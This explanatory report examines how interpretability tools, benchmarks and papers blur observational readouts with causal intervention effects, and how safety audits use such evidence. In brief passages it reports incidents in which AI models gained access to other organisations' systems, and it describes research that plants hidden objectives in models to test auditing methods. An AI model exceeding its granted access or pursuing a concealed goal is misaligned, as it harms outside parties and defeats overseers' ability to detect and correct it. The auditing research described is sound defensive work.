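"Say 8" may still be correct, because later layers could convert the feature's contribution into an 8. Ablating the feature on a few of the same passages would show whether they do, but Lin doesn't report an ablation. When Lin introduced the method, its labels became the default text users see when hovering over features from layers 16 to 25 in Gemma-2-2B's attribution graphs. A user can see a label that sounds causal, an activation and a link weight together, none of which is a measured effect.

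### Where the steering results go

Neuronpedia users can steer many of the site's models and choose the steering strength, the random seed and the temperature, which controls how random the output is. They can also steer directly from some attribution graphs. This steering produces interventional evidence every day, but most of it never reaches the public data.

Neuronpedia saves steering results in its database so that it can reload them quickly, but other people can't browse them unless the user shares the link. If fifty people steer with a feature and nothing happens, the next visitor to the feature's page won't know that they tried. People are more likely to share a striking result than a dull one, so shared links probably overstate how often steering works.

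The readouts, by contrast, are easy to obtain in bulk. Neuronpedia's *API and Exports* provides programmatic access to features, explanations and activations, and full downloads for some SAEs. Neuronpedia describes its collection as more than five terabytes of "activations, explanations, and metadata". A researcher building a dataset from these downloads will therefore start with plenty of observational evidence and little or no interventional evidence.

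Individual steering runs can contain personal prompts, which is a good reason to keep them private. A site could still run a standard experiment on every feature, with the same prompts and steering strengths, and publish the results. This would take far more compute than collecting activations, because each feature needs its own runs.

### SAEBench

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compares whole SAEs instead of individual features. Its eight metrics provide several kinds of evidence. Neuronpedia hosts the results for more than 200 SAEs.

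| Metric | What the researchers change | What they score | Evidence kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | A layer's activations, replaced by the SAE's reconstruction | The model's next-token predictions | Intervention effect |
| Automated interpretability | Nothing | How well labels predict activations | Readout |
| Sparse probing | Nothing | Accuracy of a probe on a few features | Readout |
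| Feature absorption | Nothing | How features share a probe's direction | Readout |
| RAVEL | Selected features | The model's answers | Intervention effect |
| Unlearning | Selected features | The model's answers | Intervention effect |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Selected features | A probe's accuracy | Ablation scored on a probe |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Selected features | Accuracy of several probes | Ablation scored on probes |

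*Loss recovered* compares three runs of the model. If H is its loss (prediction error) with the original activations, H* its loss with the SAE's reconstruction, and H₀ its loss with the layer set to zero, the score is

(H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

If these losses are 2.0, 2.2 and 10, the score is 0.975, which sounds nearly perfect. If setting the layer to its mean gave a loss of 4 and we used that as the baseline instead, the same SAE would score 0.90. The metric measures a real intervention effect, but the effect is that of the whole reconstruction, so it provides no evidence about any single feature.

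*RAVEL* is closer to what an auditor would want. It replaces feature activations for the word "Paris" with those from "Tokyo", then checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still answering that people there speak French. The score averages how well the method makes the intended change and how well it leaves other facts unchanged.

SCR and TPP are the hardest to classify. For TPP, the researchers train a probe for each of several classes, such as professions, and ablate the features most relevant to one class. The score is the average fall in accuracy for the targeted probe minus the average fall for the others. If the targeted probe loses 20 percentage points and the others lose 2, the score is 0.18.

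TPP measures how ablating SAE features changes the results of linear probes. It never runs the language model with the edit, so the score is not an effect of intervening on the model, though it can sound like one. Karvonen and colleagues mention this as an advantage, because the metric needs only the SAE and previously recorded activations. A linear probe computes w·h + b, so ablating a feature with activation z and direction d changes the probe's result by −z(w·d), which can be calculated from stored numbers. A high TPP score shows that different probes rely on different features. The score doesn't show whether the model relies on any of them, and work on truth probes has shown that a model may make little use of a direction that a probe reads accurately.

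The metric for *feature absorption* changed from interventional to observational. It measures how often a feature such as "starts with S" fails to activate because a more specific feature has taken over its role. The original metric included the effect of ablating the more specific feature on a spelling task. In the first version of SAEBench's web page, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) explain that ablation doesn't work in later layers, once the model has moved the first-letter information to another token, so they replaced it with a calculation based on a probe's direction. The reason is sensible, but comparing an absorption score from before the change with one from SAEBench means comparing an interventional metric with an observational one.

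The thresholds in the absorption metric also changed between SAEBench's first release and the 2025 paper. Neuronpedia keeps the results from December 2024 and January 2025 as separate releases, which makes such changes easier to notice.

#### Does SAEBench combine the metrics?

Karvonen and colleagues give no overall score, arguing that it would need arbitrary weights because users have different priorities and the metrics differ in scale and noise. The metrics also differ in the kind of evidence they provide, which is another reason not to combine them. They do summarise the results by saying that one SAE design, Matryoshka, performs best on five of the eight metrics: absorption, sparse probing, SCR, TPP and RAVEL. This count weights every metric equally, although RAVEL is the only one of the five that measures how the model responds to an edit.

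Interventional metrics can be unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds and calculated how far apart two single scores must be to differ meaningfully. For TPP with 50 ablated features, the average score was 0.094 and the required gap was 0.083, so most comparisons would be noise. With 500 ablated features, both SCR and TPP scores fell as SAEs received more training. Chanin concludes that researchers should not use either metric to evaluate SAEs.

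The most reliable metric in the audit was a readout, a version of sparse probing that SAEBench added after publication. It uses 113 datasets instead of five, and score differences as small as 0.004 to 0.008 are meaningful.

RAVEL's average was just as stable, with a threshold of 0.004, but the half that measures intended changes had a threshold of 0.075. The average could vary so little only if the other half moved in the opposite direction from run to run. A dataset that stored only the average would not show this, even though both halves are intervention effects. Chanin could not check RAVEL against known correct features because the synthetic data for that test contained no language.

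### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The benchmark *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) lets researchers find important parts of a model by any method, then scores every submission with interventions. It has two leaderboards, one for circuits and one for features that represent a particular variable.

To score a circuit C, they leave it intact and patch everything outside it with activations from a contrasting prompt. With m as the model's preference between two answers, the circuit's faithfulness is

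f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where N is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every component patched. A circuit that behaves like the whole model has f = 1. Mueller and colleagues calculate f for circuits of ten sizes, then measure the area between the resulting curve and 1, so a lower score is better. The table shows some results for the Mary-and-John task.

| How the method ranks connections | Evidence it uses | GPT-2 | Qwen-2.5 |
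|---|---|---|---|
| Patches each connection separately | Intervention effects | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Averages gradients over several steps | Gradient estimates | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Compares recorded vectors for similarity | Readouts | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Chooses at random | None | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The methods use different evidence to choose a circuit, and that evidence can include readouts. But every score in the last two columns is an intervention effect, so the table doesn't mix kinds of evidence.

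Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons for the weak result for patching in Qwen-2.5. They may have used too few examples, because the method is slow, and the effects of patching connections one at a time may not predict the effect of patching many together. The second explanation fits the earlier results on sets of features and backup components. An effect measured correctly for one connection can still be a poor guide to choosing a whole circuit.

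The scoring also favours methods that use contrasting prompts. Circuits found this way did better than those found with mean ablation, which Mueller and colleagues expected because the benchmark itself patches from contrasting prompts. These prompts are part of the dataset and every submission uses the same ones, so the comparison is at least consistent and a reader can look up what it involved.

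The second leaderboard tests whether selected features represent a variable such as the carried 1 in an addition. A researcher runs "17 + 25" but patches in the features from "30 + 47", which involves no carrying. If the features represent the carry and nothing else, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. No method located this variable well. On multiple-choice questions in Gemma-2-2B, directions trained with DAS transferred the answer in 95% of patches on average, compared with 89% for selected neurons and 76% for selected SAE features. DAS sometimes exploits pathways the model doesn't normally use, and the benchmark's interventions can't rule this out, so the high DAS score doesn't prove that the model normally uses those directions.

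### Reference feature atlases

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) proposes a format with much stricter rules about evidence. An auditor usually has to train and label a new set of features for each model. Wu and Che instead train one shared set, the atlas, on several reference models. To audit a new model, they fit a linear decoder that predicts its activations from the atlas features.

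Each atlas entry contains example texts, a short description by a language model, and the feature's decoder support for each model, which measures how large a role the feature has in reconstructing that model's activations. The descriptions appear under the heading "LLM hypothesis", whereas Neuronpedia calls similar text "Explanations". The atlas's heading makes an auditor less likely to mistake a description such as "Conflict, aggression, or harmful interpersonal action" for a finding.

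Wu and Che also rule that "Prompt-active alone is not enough" for evidence about the audited model. The atlas's encoder reads only the reference models, so when a phishing feature is active on a prompt, the pattern is present in their activations but may not be in the audited model's. The activation counts as evidence about the audited model only if the feature also has decoder support in that model, matches a difference in the model's behaviour, or responds to an intervention.

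Decoder support comes from a regression on recorded activations, so it is observational evidence, and so is a match with behaviour. Only an intervention would show that a feature affects the output, so Wu and Che require one when a report makes a causal claim about the audited model. Their report template has separate fields for evidence about the feature, the model's profile, its behaviour, the causal test and scope. The scope field includes the reference models, the prompts and any unresolved caveats.

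#### Finding planted objectives

To test the method, Wu and Che trained versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B to promote a fictional dessert brand, defend Ptolemy's epicycles or bring up the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They subtracted the atlas's reconstruction from each model's activations and trained a small SAE on what was left. Then they ranked the SAE's features by how much more active each was in transcripts with the planted objective than in control transcripts.

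A feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs, three with each model family, using different random seeds. Wu and Che trained two alternatives, an ordinary SAE and a crosscoder (a kind of SAE trained on two models together), on the Mistral models but not the Qwen models. The best feature for the planted objective had an average rank of 12 with the ordinary SAE and 9 with the crosscoder.

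The ranks are readouts, and they show that the method can direct an auditor to the right feature when the prompts already elicit the behaviour. Wu and Che attribute the advantage to removing what the atlas explains, so that common patterns no longer take up space. The training data may also have helped, since the small SAE learned from a few hundred transcripts, many of them about the planted objective, while each alternative was trained on 400 million tokens.

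For the causal test, they combined the six most strongly contrasting features into one direction and applied it at every step while the model wrote its answer. The table shows the share of answers with the planted objective, averaged over the three objectives and both models.

| Steering strength | Answers with the planted objective |
|---|---|
| None | 1.000 |
| −14 | 0.588 |
| −15 | 0.050 |
| −16 | 0.000 |

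The intervention clearly affects the behaviour. Applying the direction only while the model read the prompt had no effect, even at −64. It is less clear that the edit removed the objective and left everything else intact. Wu and Che note that such edits can make answers generic, and a generic answer would also count as a success. The control answers never contained the objective, even before the edit, so their rate could not have revealed damage to the answers. A separate score for answer quality would have helped, and the template includes a check of this kind.

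Wu and Che plan to release their code, but for now their atlas is only a design in a paper. *Action Atlas*, a public dataset about the robot-control model GR00T N1.5, separates observational and interventional evidence simply by putting them in different folders. One folder contains readouts, such as how strongly each feature's activation differs when a concept is present. Another links to videos of 40 baseline runs and 19,530 runs in which researchers ablated a concept, and lists each run's task and whether the robot succeeded.

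### Has anyone been misled?

There seems to be no documented case of someone mistaking a readout from one of these tools for an intervention effect and reaching a wrong conclusion as a result. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because documenting a case would require tracing a published claim back to the stored number and then running the missing experiment.

Some descriptions of TPP could lead to this mistake. The first SAEBench web page described it as a measure of "causally isolating a single probe", which is accurate, but a reader could overlook the word "probe". *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025), a later paper that uses the benchmark, describes the metric as measuring "causal specificity" and its high scores as a sign of "causally isolated features". These phrases don't mention the probe, so a reader could easily assume that the researchers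 had tested the model's own behaviour.

Neuronpedia's newsletter on replacement and completeness scores describes simplified graphs from one project as "validated via" those scores, which were about 0.54 and 0.83. The scores are a reasonable check on how much of the graph the features account for, but readers could also take "validated" to mean that someone had tested the graph by intervening on the model.

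### The tools compared

| Tool | Is the evidence kind stated? | Are intervention settings stored? | Can users filter by kind? | Are kinds merged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia attribution graphs | No | No field for them | No | Yes, in some labels |
| Neuronpedia feature pages | Only through headings such as "Correlated Neurons" | No; steering results are separate and private by default | No | Yes, in some labels |
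| SAEBench | Partly, in the descriptions of the metrics | Yes, in the paper, for each metric | By metric only | No overall score, but the "five of eight" summary counts them together |
| MIB | Yes, all scores come from interventions | Yes, the contrasting prompts are fixed and public for the open test set | Not needed for the scores | No |
| Reference feature atlases | Yes, through separate fields | Partly; the template asks for the effect and side effects, but not explicitly for the strength | Possible with the template, but no public tool yet | No |
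| *Action Atlas* | Yes, through separate folders | Partly; the task and outcome are listed | By folder | No |

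## How papers word their findings, and the disclosure rules proposed

When a dataset doesn't show whether a number is observational or interventional evidence, a user can check the source paper, but this helps only if the paper's wording matches its method. Two surveys from 2026 found that strong wording is common, although the rate depends heavily on who does the scoring. In most cases, the researchers had carried out an intervention and then claimed more than it had shown. Describing a readout as a cause was less common, but only because the surveyed papers contained few claims based on readouts.

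### Scoring sentences against methods

Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers published between 2021 and 2026. Using a codebook that assigned methods and phrases to Pearl's three levels, they rated each claim twice, once for the method behind it and once for its wording. The *claim-evidence gap* is the wording's level minus the method's, or zero if the method's level is at least as high.

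| Level | Methods | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | Probes, recorded activations, attention maps | "correlates with", "predicts", "is decodable from", "activates on" |
| 2. Intervention | Patching, ablation, steering, edits to weights | "causally affects", "mediates", "influences", "is sufficient for" |
| 3. Counterfactual | Tests of necessity, proofs that a mechanism is unique | "encodes", "represents", "computes", "controls", "stores", "the circuit" |

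Suppose a researcher trains a probe to detect plural nouns and writes that the model "encodes" plurality. The method is on level 1 and the wording is on level 3, so the gap is 2. If a researcher patches a few attention heads and calls them "the circuit" for a task, the gap is 1. Joshi and colleagues scored hedged wording such as "may encode" the same as "encodes" because they wanted to measure what someone skimming the paper could take away.

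Of the 185 scorable claims, 99 (53.5%) had a gap. The rate was almost the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so a lack of space doesn't explain the strong wording. The rate was highest in papers that search for circuits (64% on average) and lowest in applied work (35%).

Only 23 claims had a gap of two levels, which always means a readout described in level-3 terms. The published totals show that about 36 of the 186 claims were based on readouts and 150 on interventions. Readouts therefore account for 23 to 36 of the 99 gaps and interventions for the rest, but researchers overstated readouts at a higher rate. They overstated at least 23 of about 36 readouts, or nearly two thirds, compared with at most about half of the interventions. A reader who finds "encodes" or "represents" in a paper based only on probes has good reason to check the method.

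Joshi and colleagues name two papers as examples of good wording. One evaluates SAEs by intervention and refers to features that "mediate" knowledge. The other concerns probes in a deployed monitoring system and reports that "probes fail to generalise". Both describe how a method performed and make no further claim about what the model does internally.

### How reliable is the 53.5%?

Claude Opus 4.5 extracted and scored the claims in an interactive session under human oversight. Of 43 claims checked against the original papers, 84% needed no correction, and most of the errors were about where in the paper a claim appeared. Seven models, including Opus 4.5, then scored all 186 claims using a single fixed prompt.

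The models' gap rates in the rerun ranged from 34.4% for DeepSeek V3 to 65.6% for Mistral Large, with a median of 50.5%. Opus 4.5 found gaps in 41.9% of claims, almost 12 percentage points fewer than in the interactive session. Joshi and colleagues also tried a more conservative coding that excluded 12 gaps that came only from a definite article or a conventional verb, which lowered the original rate to 47.0%. They conclude that the true figure is between 47 and 54%, but the spread between models suggests that it could be from a third to two thirds. They chose papers to cover the main methods instead of sampling at random, so the rate may not hold for the whole field.

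The models' ratings agreed more on methods than on the wording of claims. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.66 for the method's level and 0.56 for the claim's. Only the first figure reaches the threshold of 0.6 that Joshi and colleagues set before seeing the data. All seven models chose the same level for 70% of methods but only 34% of claims. These figures may overstate how reliable the ratings are, since the models were trained on much of the same text and could share the same mistakes.

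In a dataset, labels for a study's method will be more consistent than labels for the strength of its claims, because people can agree more easily on what a researcher did than on what the researcher's sentence means.

The paper's own inconsistencies show how hard the wording is to classify. The codebook puts "encodes" on level 3. According to an appendix on common mistakes, saying a concept is encoded requires evidence that the model uses it, such as evidence from an intervention, which is on level 2. The checklist at the end gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an *association*, on level 1. The sentence about plural nouns therefore has a gap of 2 under the codebook and none under the checklist. Interchange interventions, in which a researcher swaps part of an activation between two inputs, are on level 2 in the codebook and level 3 in the checklist.

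The phrase "the circuit" suggests that no other circuit could produce the behaviour, which a successful patch doesn't show. The same appendix explains that the researcher has the right kind of evidence but hasn't ruled out the alternatives, so the mistake isn't a mismatch between levels. The codebook nevertheless counts it as a one-level gap, and Joshi and colleagues attribute most one-level gaps to papers that describe circuits in this way. So the 53.5% includes both overstatements based on the wrong kind of evidence and overstatements based on too little of the right kind.

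Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the rate as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy. The rate measures how a reader could interpret a sentence, not what the researchers meant or whether they were right. One paper used to calibrate the scoring claimed to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm. That claim counts as overstated, but several groups have replicated the paper's findings.

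### Do papers state their assumptions?

A claim worded at the right level can still depend on unstated assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked for these. For example, concluding from a patch that the model normally uses a component assumes that the patch doesn't work through a normally unused pathway. The layer-8 patch in GPT-2 probably did work through one.

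Lin and Liu use the term *validation metric substitution* for a common practice in which researchers report a good score, such as a circuit's faithfulness, instead of stating the assumptions needed for that score to support a causal claim. One coder checked ten papers, several of them very well known, for this and three related problems.

| Dimension | Question | Ten papers | Agreement in a larger audit (κ) |
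|---|---|---|---|
| A | Does the abstract make a causal claim and say what justifies it? | 2 made an explicit claim without a justification; 8 only implied a claim | 0.56 |
| B | Does the main text state the assumptions? | None had a section for them; 6 discussed some | 0.26 |
| C | Does the paper include a test that could prove an assumption false? | None did; 3 had a partial check | 0.52 |
| D | Does a validation score take the place of the assumptions? | 5 yes, 3 partly, 2 no | 0.43 |

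The two papers that did well on D, including one by Makelov and colleagues, were written to show how such scores can fail. For the last column, two people audited 30 papers, and κ (kappa) measures their agreement on the same scale as alpha.

In the larger audit, between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers gave a score in place of the assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements. All 6 SAE papers did so, compared with 2 of the 7 papers on activation patching. Lin and Liu suggest that published warnings about patching have made researchers in that area more careful. This is plausible, but the samples are small and the coders often disagreed.

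The larger audit has a serious weakness because its coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, publication details and type of method. Lin and Liu say that none of the 30 papers has a section on identification assumptions and call this their robust finding, but the result was almost guaranteed because such a section would be in the main text, which the coders didn't read. Only the ten-paper audit, which searched the main texts, provides evidence on this point, and its sample was small and hand-picked. That audit also set a demanding standard, since a paper that discussed its assumptions under "Limitations" would have counted as partial.

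The abstract-only audit still provides some evidence about what most readers see. Lin and Liu also point out that their argument doesn't depend on how common the problem is, because a causal claim needs its assumptions whether or not other papers state theirs.

### One sentence under three proposals

Each survey proposes a remedy, and a third paper proposes a system for reviewing claims after publication. A real sentence shows how the proposals differ.

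In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) sum up their result as "the hidden state knows, the answer does not say so." They gave eight language models yes/no questions about fictional worlds, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer. On 80 such questions, the models gave the answer supported by the prompt 35.0 to 52.5% of the time. A linear probe on the activations at the last prompt token recovered that answer at least 96.9% of the time in every model.

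The probe's accuracy measures only what can be read out of the model, while "knows" implies that the model has the answer in a form it could use. Ding and Zhang are otherwise careful and also ran interventions, so the question is how each proposal would connect the sentence to its evidence.

#### The seven-item checklist

Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to fill in seven items for each claim. For this sentence, the answers might be:

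| Item | Answer |
|---|---|
| 1. What am I measuring? | The accuracy of a linear probe at the last prompt token |
| 2. What level is my method on? | Association |
| 3. What level does my claim need? | At least intervention, if "knows" implies use |
| 4. Is the method's level high enough? | No, so add an intervention or weaken the claim |
| 5. Which alternatives remain? | The probe may read something that the model ignores |
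| 6. What did I vary to test robustness? | The model, the layer and the labels (shuffled as a control) |
| 7. Where does the claim apply? | Yes/no questions of this type, in open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters |

The simplest correction is to weaken the wording: "A linear probe recovers the answer supported by the prompt on at least 96.9% of these questions, while the models give that answer on about half or fewer." This version still reports the full probe result.

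The checklist is short and works for any method. Its weak point is item 3, where researchers must judge the strength of their own wording. The seven language models differed most on this judgment, and the checklist's example contradicts the codebook.

#### The five-part disclosure rule

Lin and Liu's rule applies mainly to causal claims. Researchers should:

1. state in the abstract whether the claim is causal or an association;
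2. name the strategy that identifies a causal claim;
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each;
4. test each core assumption, analyse what happens if it is violated, or state what finding would count against it;
5. explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

After the first step, a researcher meets the rule by calling the probe result an association. Ding and Zhang would have to use their interventions to make a causal claim. In one, they removed the direction that separates "yes" from "no" at layer 27 of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They then compared the model's next-word predictions for each question with those for the same question with cause and effect swapped. Removing the direction reduced the difference by 96.3%.

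Under the rule, the sentence could become: "We make a causal claim, identified by ablation, that a direction at layer 27 helps the model distinguish a question from its reverse. We assume that removing the direction disturbs nothing else the model needs to make this distinction."

Ding and Zhang tested that assumption with control directions. Removing a random direction changed the difference by less than 1%, but removing one fitted to nonsense questions reduced it by 31.7%, so some of the effect may not be specific to the direction they chose. If the assumption failed altogether, the result would show only that the edit disrupts the comparison.

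Writing the claim out in this way also shows that the ablation used 30 pairs of questions in which the prompt *agrees* with common sense, whereas "knows" referred to questions in which the two conflict. On the conflicting questions, pushing the activation along the same direction changed the model's accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points, which Ding and Zhang couldn't distinguish from no effect. Replacing the whole layer's activation at the last token with the one from a matched commonsense question corrected 57.1% of 42 wrong answers. This shows that an activation at that layer can determine the answer, but not that the model's original activation would have done so.

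The disclosure rule takes more work than the checklist, and in this case it reveals more. It is less useful for readouts, since it requires nothing further once a claim is labelled as an association.

#### Continuous review and source tracking

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, want claims to remain open to review after publication. Their paper begins with two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their methods made the results impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues propose an online platform where researchers would post replications, negative results and criticism, and gradually turn good practice into guidelines.

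The platform would also track what each claim depends on. Users would link a claim to its assumptions and to specific evidence, such as one plot in a paper, then mark each link as weak or strong. If an assumption proved false, the platform would mark the claim as doubtful and alert everyone following that claim.

Ding and Zhang's sentence could keep its wording under this system, but it would have a record attached:

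- **Claim:** the activations contain the answer supported by the prompt.
- **Evidence:** the probe's accuracy on the 80 questions and the control with shuffled labels.
- **Assumption:** the probe follows the answer and not the wording of the question.
- **Missing:** an ablation on the same questions. (For probing, Lan and colleagues' guideline is to follow up with causal interventions.)

If someone later found a pattern of words that predicted the answers equally well, anyone relying on the claim would hear about it. The other two proposals can't do this because they apply only until the paper is published.

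Lan and colleagues illustrate a full audit with an invented medical case. A model reads short patient descriptions and labels possible heart attacks as urgent. Researchers patch its components and conclude that some of them carry out the reasoning. Auditors find no fault in the prompts or baselines and reproduce the main results, but then notice that the researchers measured only the probability of "urgent". When the auditors compare the scores for "urgent" and "non-urgent", several supposedly important components have no effect or a negative one.

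For example, suppose a patch raises the probability of "urgent" from 0.2 to 0.3 and that of "non-urgent" from 0.4 to 0.6, while making irrelevant words less likely. The first measure shows a 50% increase, but "non-urgent" is still twice as likely as "urgent", so the decision hasn't changed. The study in this example carried out a real intervention and would have passed a check of its evidence level.

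Lan and colleagues suggest that software could combine the evidence for a claim into a score of how likely the claim is to be valid. Unless the links record the kind of evidence, ten similar probes could raise the score of a causal claim that nobody has tested by intervention. This would repeat the mistake of averaging readouts with intervention effects. Lan and colleagues describe the scores as suggestions for people to check, and acknowledge that they haven't yet tested the platform or recruited users.

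BlackboxNLP (2026), a workshop on interpreting language models, has already taken a smaller step by adding a special track on the reproducibility and reliability of interpretability analyses. Reproducing a result can show that the reported number is right, but it can't show that the paper describes that number accurately.

#### Narrower checklists

For scores that language models give to automatic feature labels, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) recommends that researchers report details such as the name and version of the model that wrote the labels. It also recommends repeating the evaluation while varying one factor, such as that model or the text, and treating the scores with caution if their intraclass correlation, a measure of how consistent they are between runs, is below 0.5.

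Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, propose ten disclosure items for methods that divide a prediction among a model's *inputs*. They argue that every such method depends on choices that users rarely see, such as which reference input to compare against. They also class all gradient-based attributions as associational, as Joshi and colleagues do.

### Would researchers just tick the boxes?

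Experience with checklists elsewhere gives some reason to worry. Conferences on natural language processing (NLP) have required authors to complete a reproducibility checklist with items such as the number of parameters in each model. As *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) explains, authors had to state whether their paper included the information, but didn't have to include it. According to *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026), Magnusson and colleagues analyzed 10,405 submissions and found that some authors had given the same answer to every item. Papers with more "yes" answers also had higher acceptance rates, which gives authors a reason to answer "yes".

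Animal research has had similar trouble with ARRIVE, a set of guidelines for reporting experiments. According to *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies*, only 18 of 250 studies from 2018 reported following the guidelines, and none of the 18 came close to following them fully. Three included a completed checklist, and some of the answers didn't match the papers. But the article also cites evidence that reporting improved in ten *Nature* journals that made a checklist mandatory, compared with similar journals. Checklists can evidently help when a journal enforces them, but endorsing a guideline achieves little by itself.

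Lin and Liu expect some researchers to write empty boilerplate and want reviewers to look for substance. A more reliable solution is to ask for things that an outsider can check. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) proposes this for claims about circuits. Researchers list every analysis choice that a competent person could defend, run all the combinations, and use published code to determine which claim each one supports. They then report

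π* = max n_c / N

where N is the number of combinations and n_c is the number that support claim c. Suppose two ablation methods, three prompt sets and five random seeds give 30 combinations, and the most common claim follows from 24 of them. Then π* is 0.8, which fails if the rule allows only 10% disagreement. Anyone with the code can recompute the figure.

So far the paper has applied this to one model and one task. π* also doesn't distinguish observational from interventional evidence. If thirty versions of the same probe all agreed, π* would be 1 even with no interventions.

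Another option is to set written rules for which results permit which claims. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this for experiments on whether language models can report changes to their own activations. For example, if a model can tell real changes from sham ones but can't describe them better than an observer could, researchers may claim only "perturbation sensitivity without demonstrated semantic access". When the results are mixed, they report the lowest level of claim whose conditions the results fully satisfy. Researchers then have much less discretion over their wording, and a reviewer can check the conclusion against the rule.

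### The cost to exploratory work

A young field needs quick, speculative studies, and long forms could discourage them. All three proposals try to limit the burden. Joshi and colleagues say their checklist isn't meant to discourage exploratory work. Lin and Liu exempt papers that describe associations from every step after the first. Lan and colleagues want minimal guidelines that the community can revise or remove.

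Replacing "knows" with "a probe recovers" in a claim takes a few seconds and requires no new experiment. Automatic checks of wording are cheap, since the 1,468 classifications for Joshi and colleagues' survey cost about $139, less than ten cents each. Given how much the models disagreed, though, such checks are better for flagging sentences than for rejecting papers.

The numbered section of assumptions takes more work, especially if researchers test each one. But Lin and Liu also accept a statement of what finding would count against the assumption, so an exploratory paper could comply in a paragraph. The objection would be much stronger against a rule that required an intervention for every published readout, which none of the three proposals does.

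Some researchers would object that interpretability should be judged by whether it works, for example by whether steering produces the desired behaviour. This argument is good for probes that only have to detect something, but less convincing for steering. Joshi and colleagues point out that a method can succeed on a test set and fail on new prompts, and Lan and colleagues note that somebody still has to define what "steering well" means.

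### Are these words mere convention?

Many specialists use "encodes" to mean "is decodable from", and other specialists understand them. Joshi and colleagues accept this, and take the equal rates in abstracts and main texts as a sign of a field-wide convention. If they are right, part of the 53.5% reflects word choice rather than mistaken beliefs.

Ding and Zhang, for example, make such a convention explicit. They define "encode" by three conditions: a linear probe recovers the answer, the probe gives the opposite answer when the question is reversed, and control directions do no better than chance. All three are readouts, although the second also requires changing the input. Their statement that the models encode the answer is accurate by this definition and won't mislead a reader who knows the definition. The codebook would still give the statement a gap of 2.

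Definitions help less when papers define the same terms differently. Barez and colleagues describe high probe accuracy as showing that a concept can be "reliably decoded". They don't count probing alone as mechanistic interpretability, because it generally doesn't explain how the model works. Joshi and colleagues themselves treat "encodes" in three ways within one paper. If specialists can't apply a convention consistently, it gives little protection to an auditor or policymaker who has never heard of it.

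Neither survey tested how readers understand these words, so we don't know how often the words mislead them. (A later section covers the evidence on causal wording in health research.) The risk is probably greater in datasets than in papers, because a dataset rarely includes the definition along with the word. If someone copied "encodes the causal answer" from Ding and Zhang's paper into a feature label, people reading the label wouldn't see the three conditions given in the paper.

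## Interpretability evidence in safety audits

Developers usually release an AI model with a *system card*, a long report on the model's abilities and behaviour in safety tests. Some now include findings about the model's internals. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has also investigated incidents in which its models gained access to other organisations' systems. Outsiders can't repeat most of this work without the model's weights, so they depend on how the developer words its findings.

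The first internal evidence in these audits is often a readout. Researchers then test some readouts by intervention and support others only with more readouts. Whether readouts alone are enough depends on the question.

| Audit question | Evidence needed | What a readout alone leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model doing X? | A readout with known error rates on the kind of text it will monitor | Little, if the error rates hold |
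| Why did the model do X? | A rerun of the same situation with the suspected cause changed | Whether the quantity is a cause or a by-product |
| Will a fix stop X? | A trial of the fix on new prompts, including its side effects | Whether other components take over, and what else changes |
| Is X absent? | A search of the relevant situations, with a known rate of finding X where it exists | Whether the search missed it |

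### Describing activations in words

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic audited it with *natural language autoencoders* (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA consists of two language models. The first receives a single activation from the audited model and writes a description of under 500 tokens. The second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, much as with an SAE, but with text in place of a list of features. The NLAs in the paper account for 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

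A description from a natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a readout, because the NLA works only from a recording, though the description can read like an account of the model's thoughts. In its public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Anthropic writes that it has used the tool "to understand what Claude is thinking".

NLA descriptions also contain false statements. Given a text about Korean historical records, an NLA referred to a specific chronicle that the text never mentions. Claims about general themes were true more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were true more often than isolated ones. The researchers could establish this only for claims about the text, which can be checked against the text itself. There is no such check for claims about what the model believes, so the researchers recommend using NLAs to generate hypotheses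 and other methods to test them.

### Looking for causes in the Opus 4.6 audit

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such transcripts, the NLA descriptions referred to the language of the answer well before the model used it, and hardly ever to other foreign languages. One prompt contained the word "vodka", but when the researchers changed it to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples.

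This finding no longer depends on the NLA, because Anthropic's staff can read the malformed examples themselves. The examples are a plausible cause of the language switching, but this has not yet been demonstrated. The full test would be to repair the examples, retrain the model and see whether it stops switching languages.

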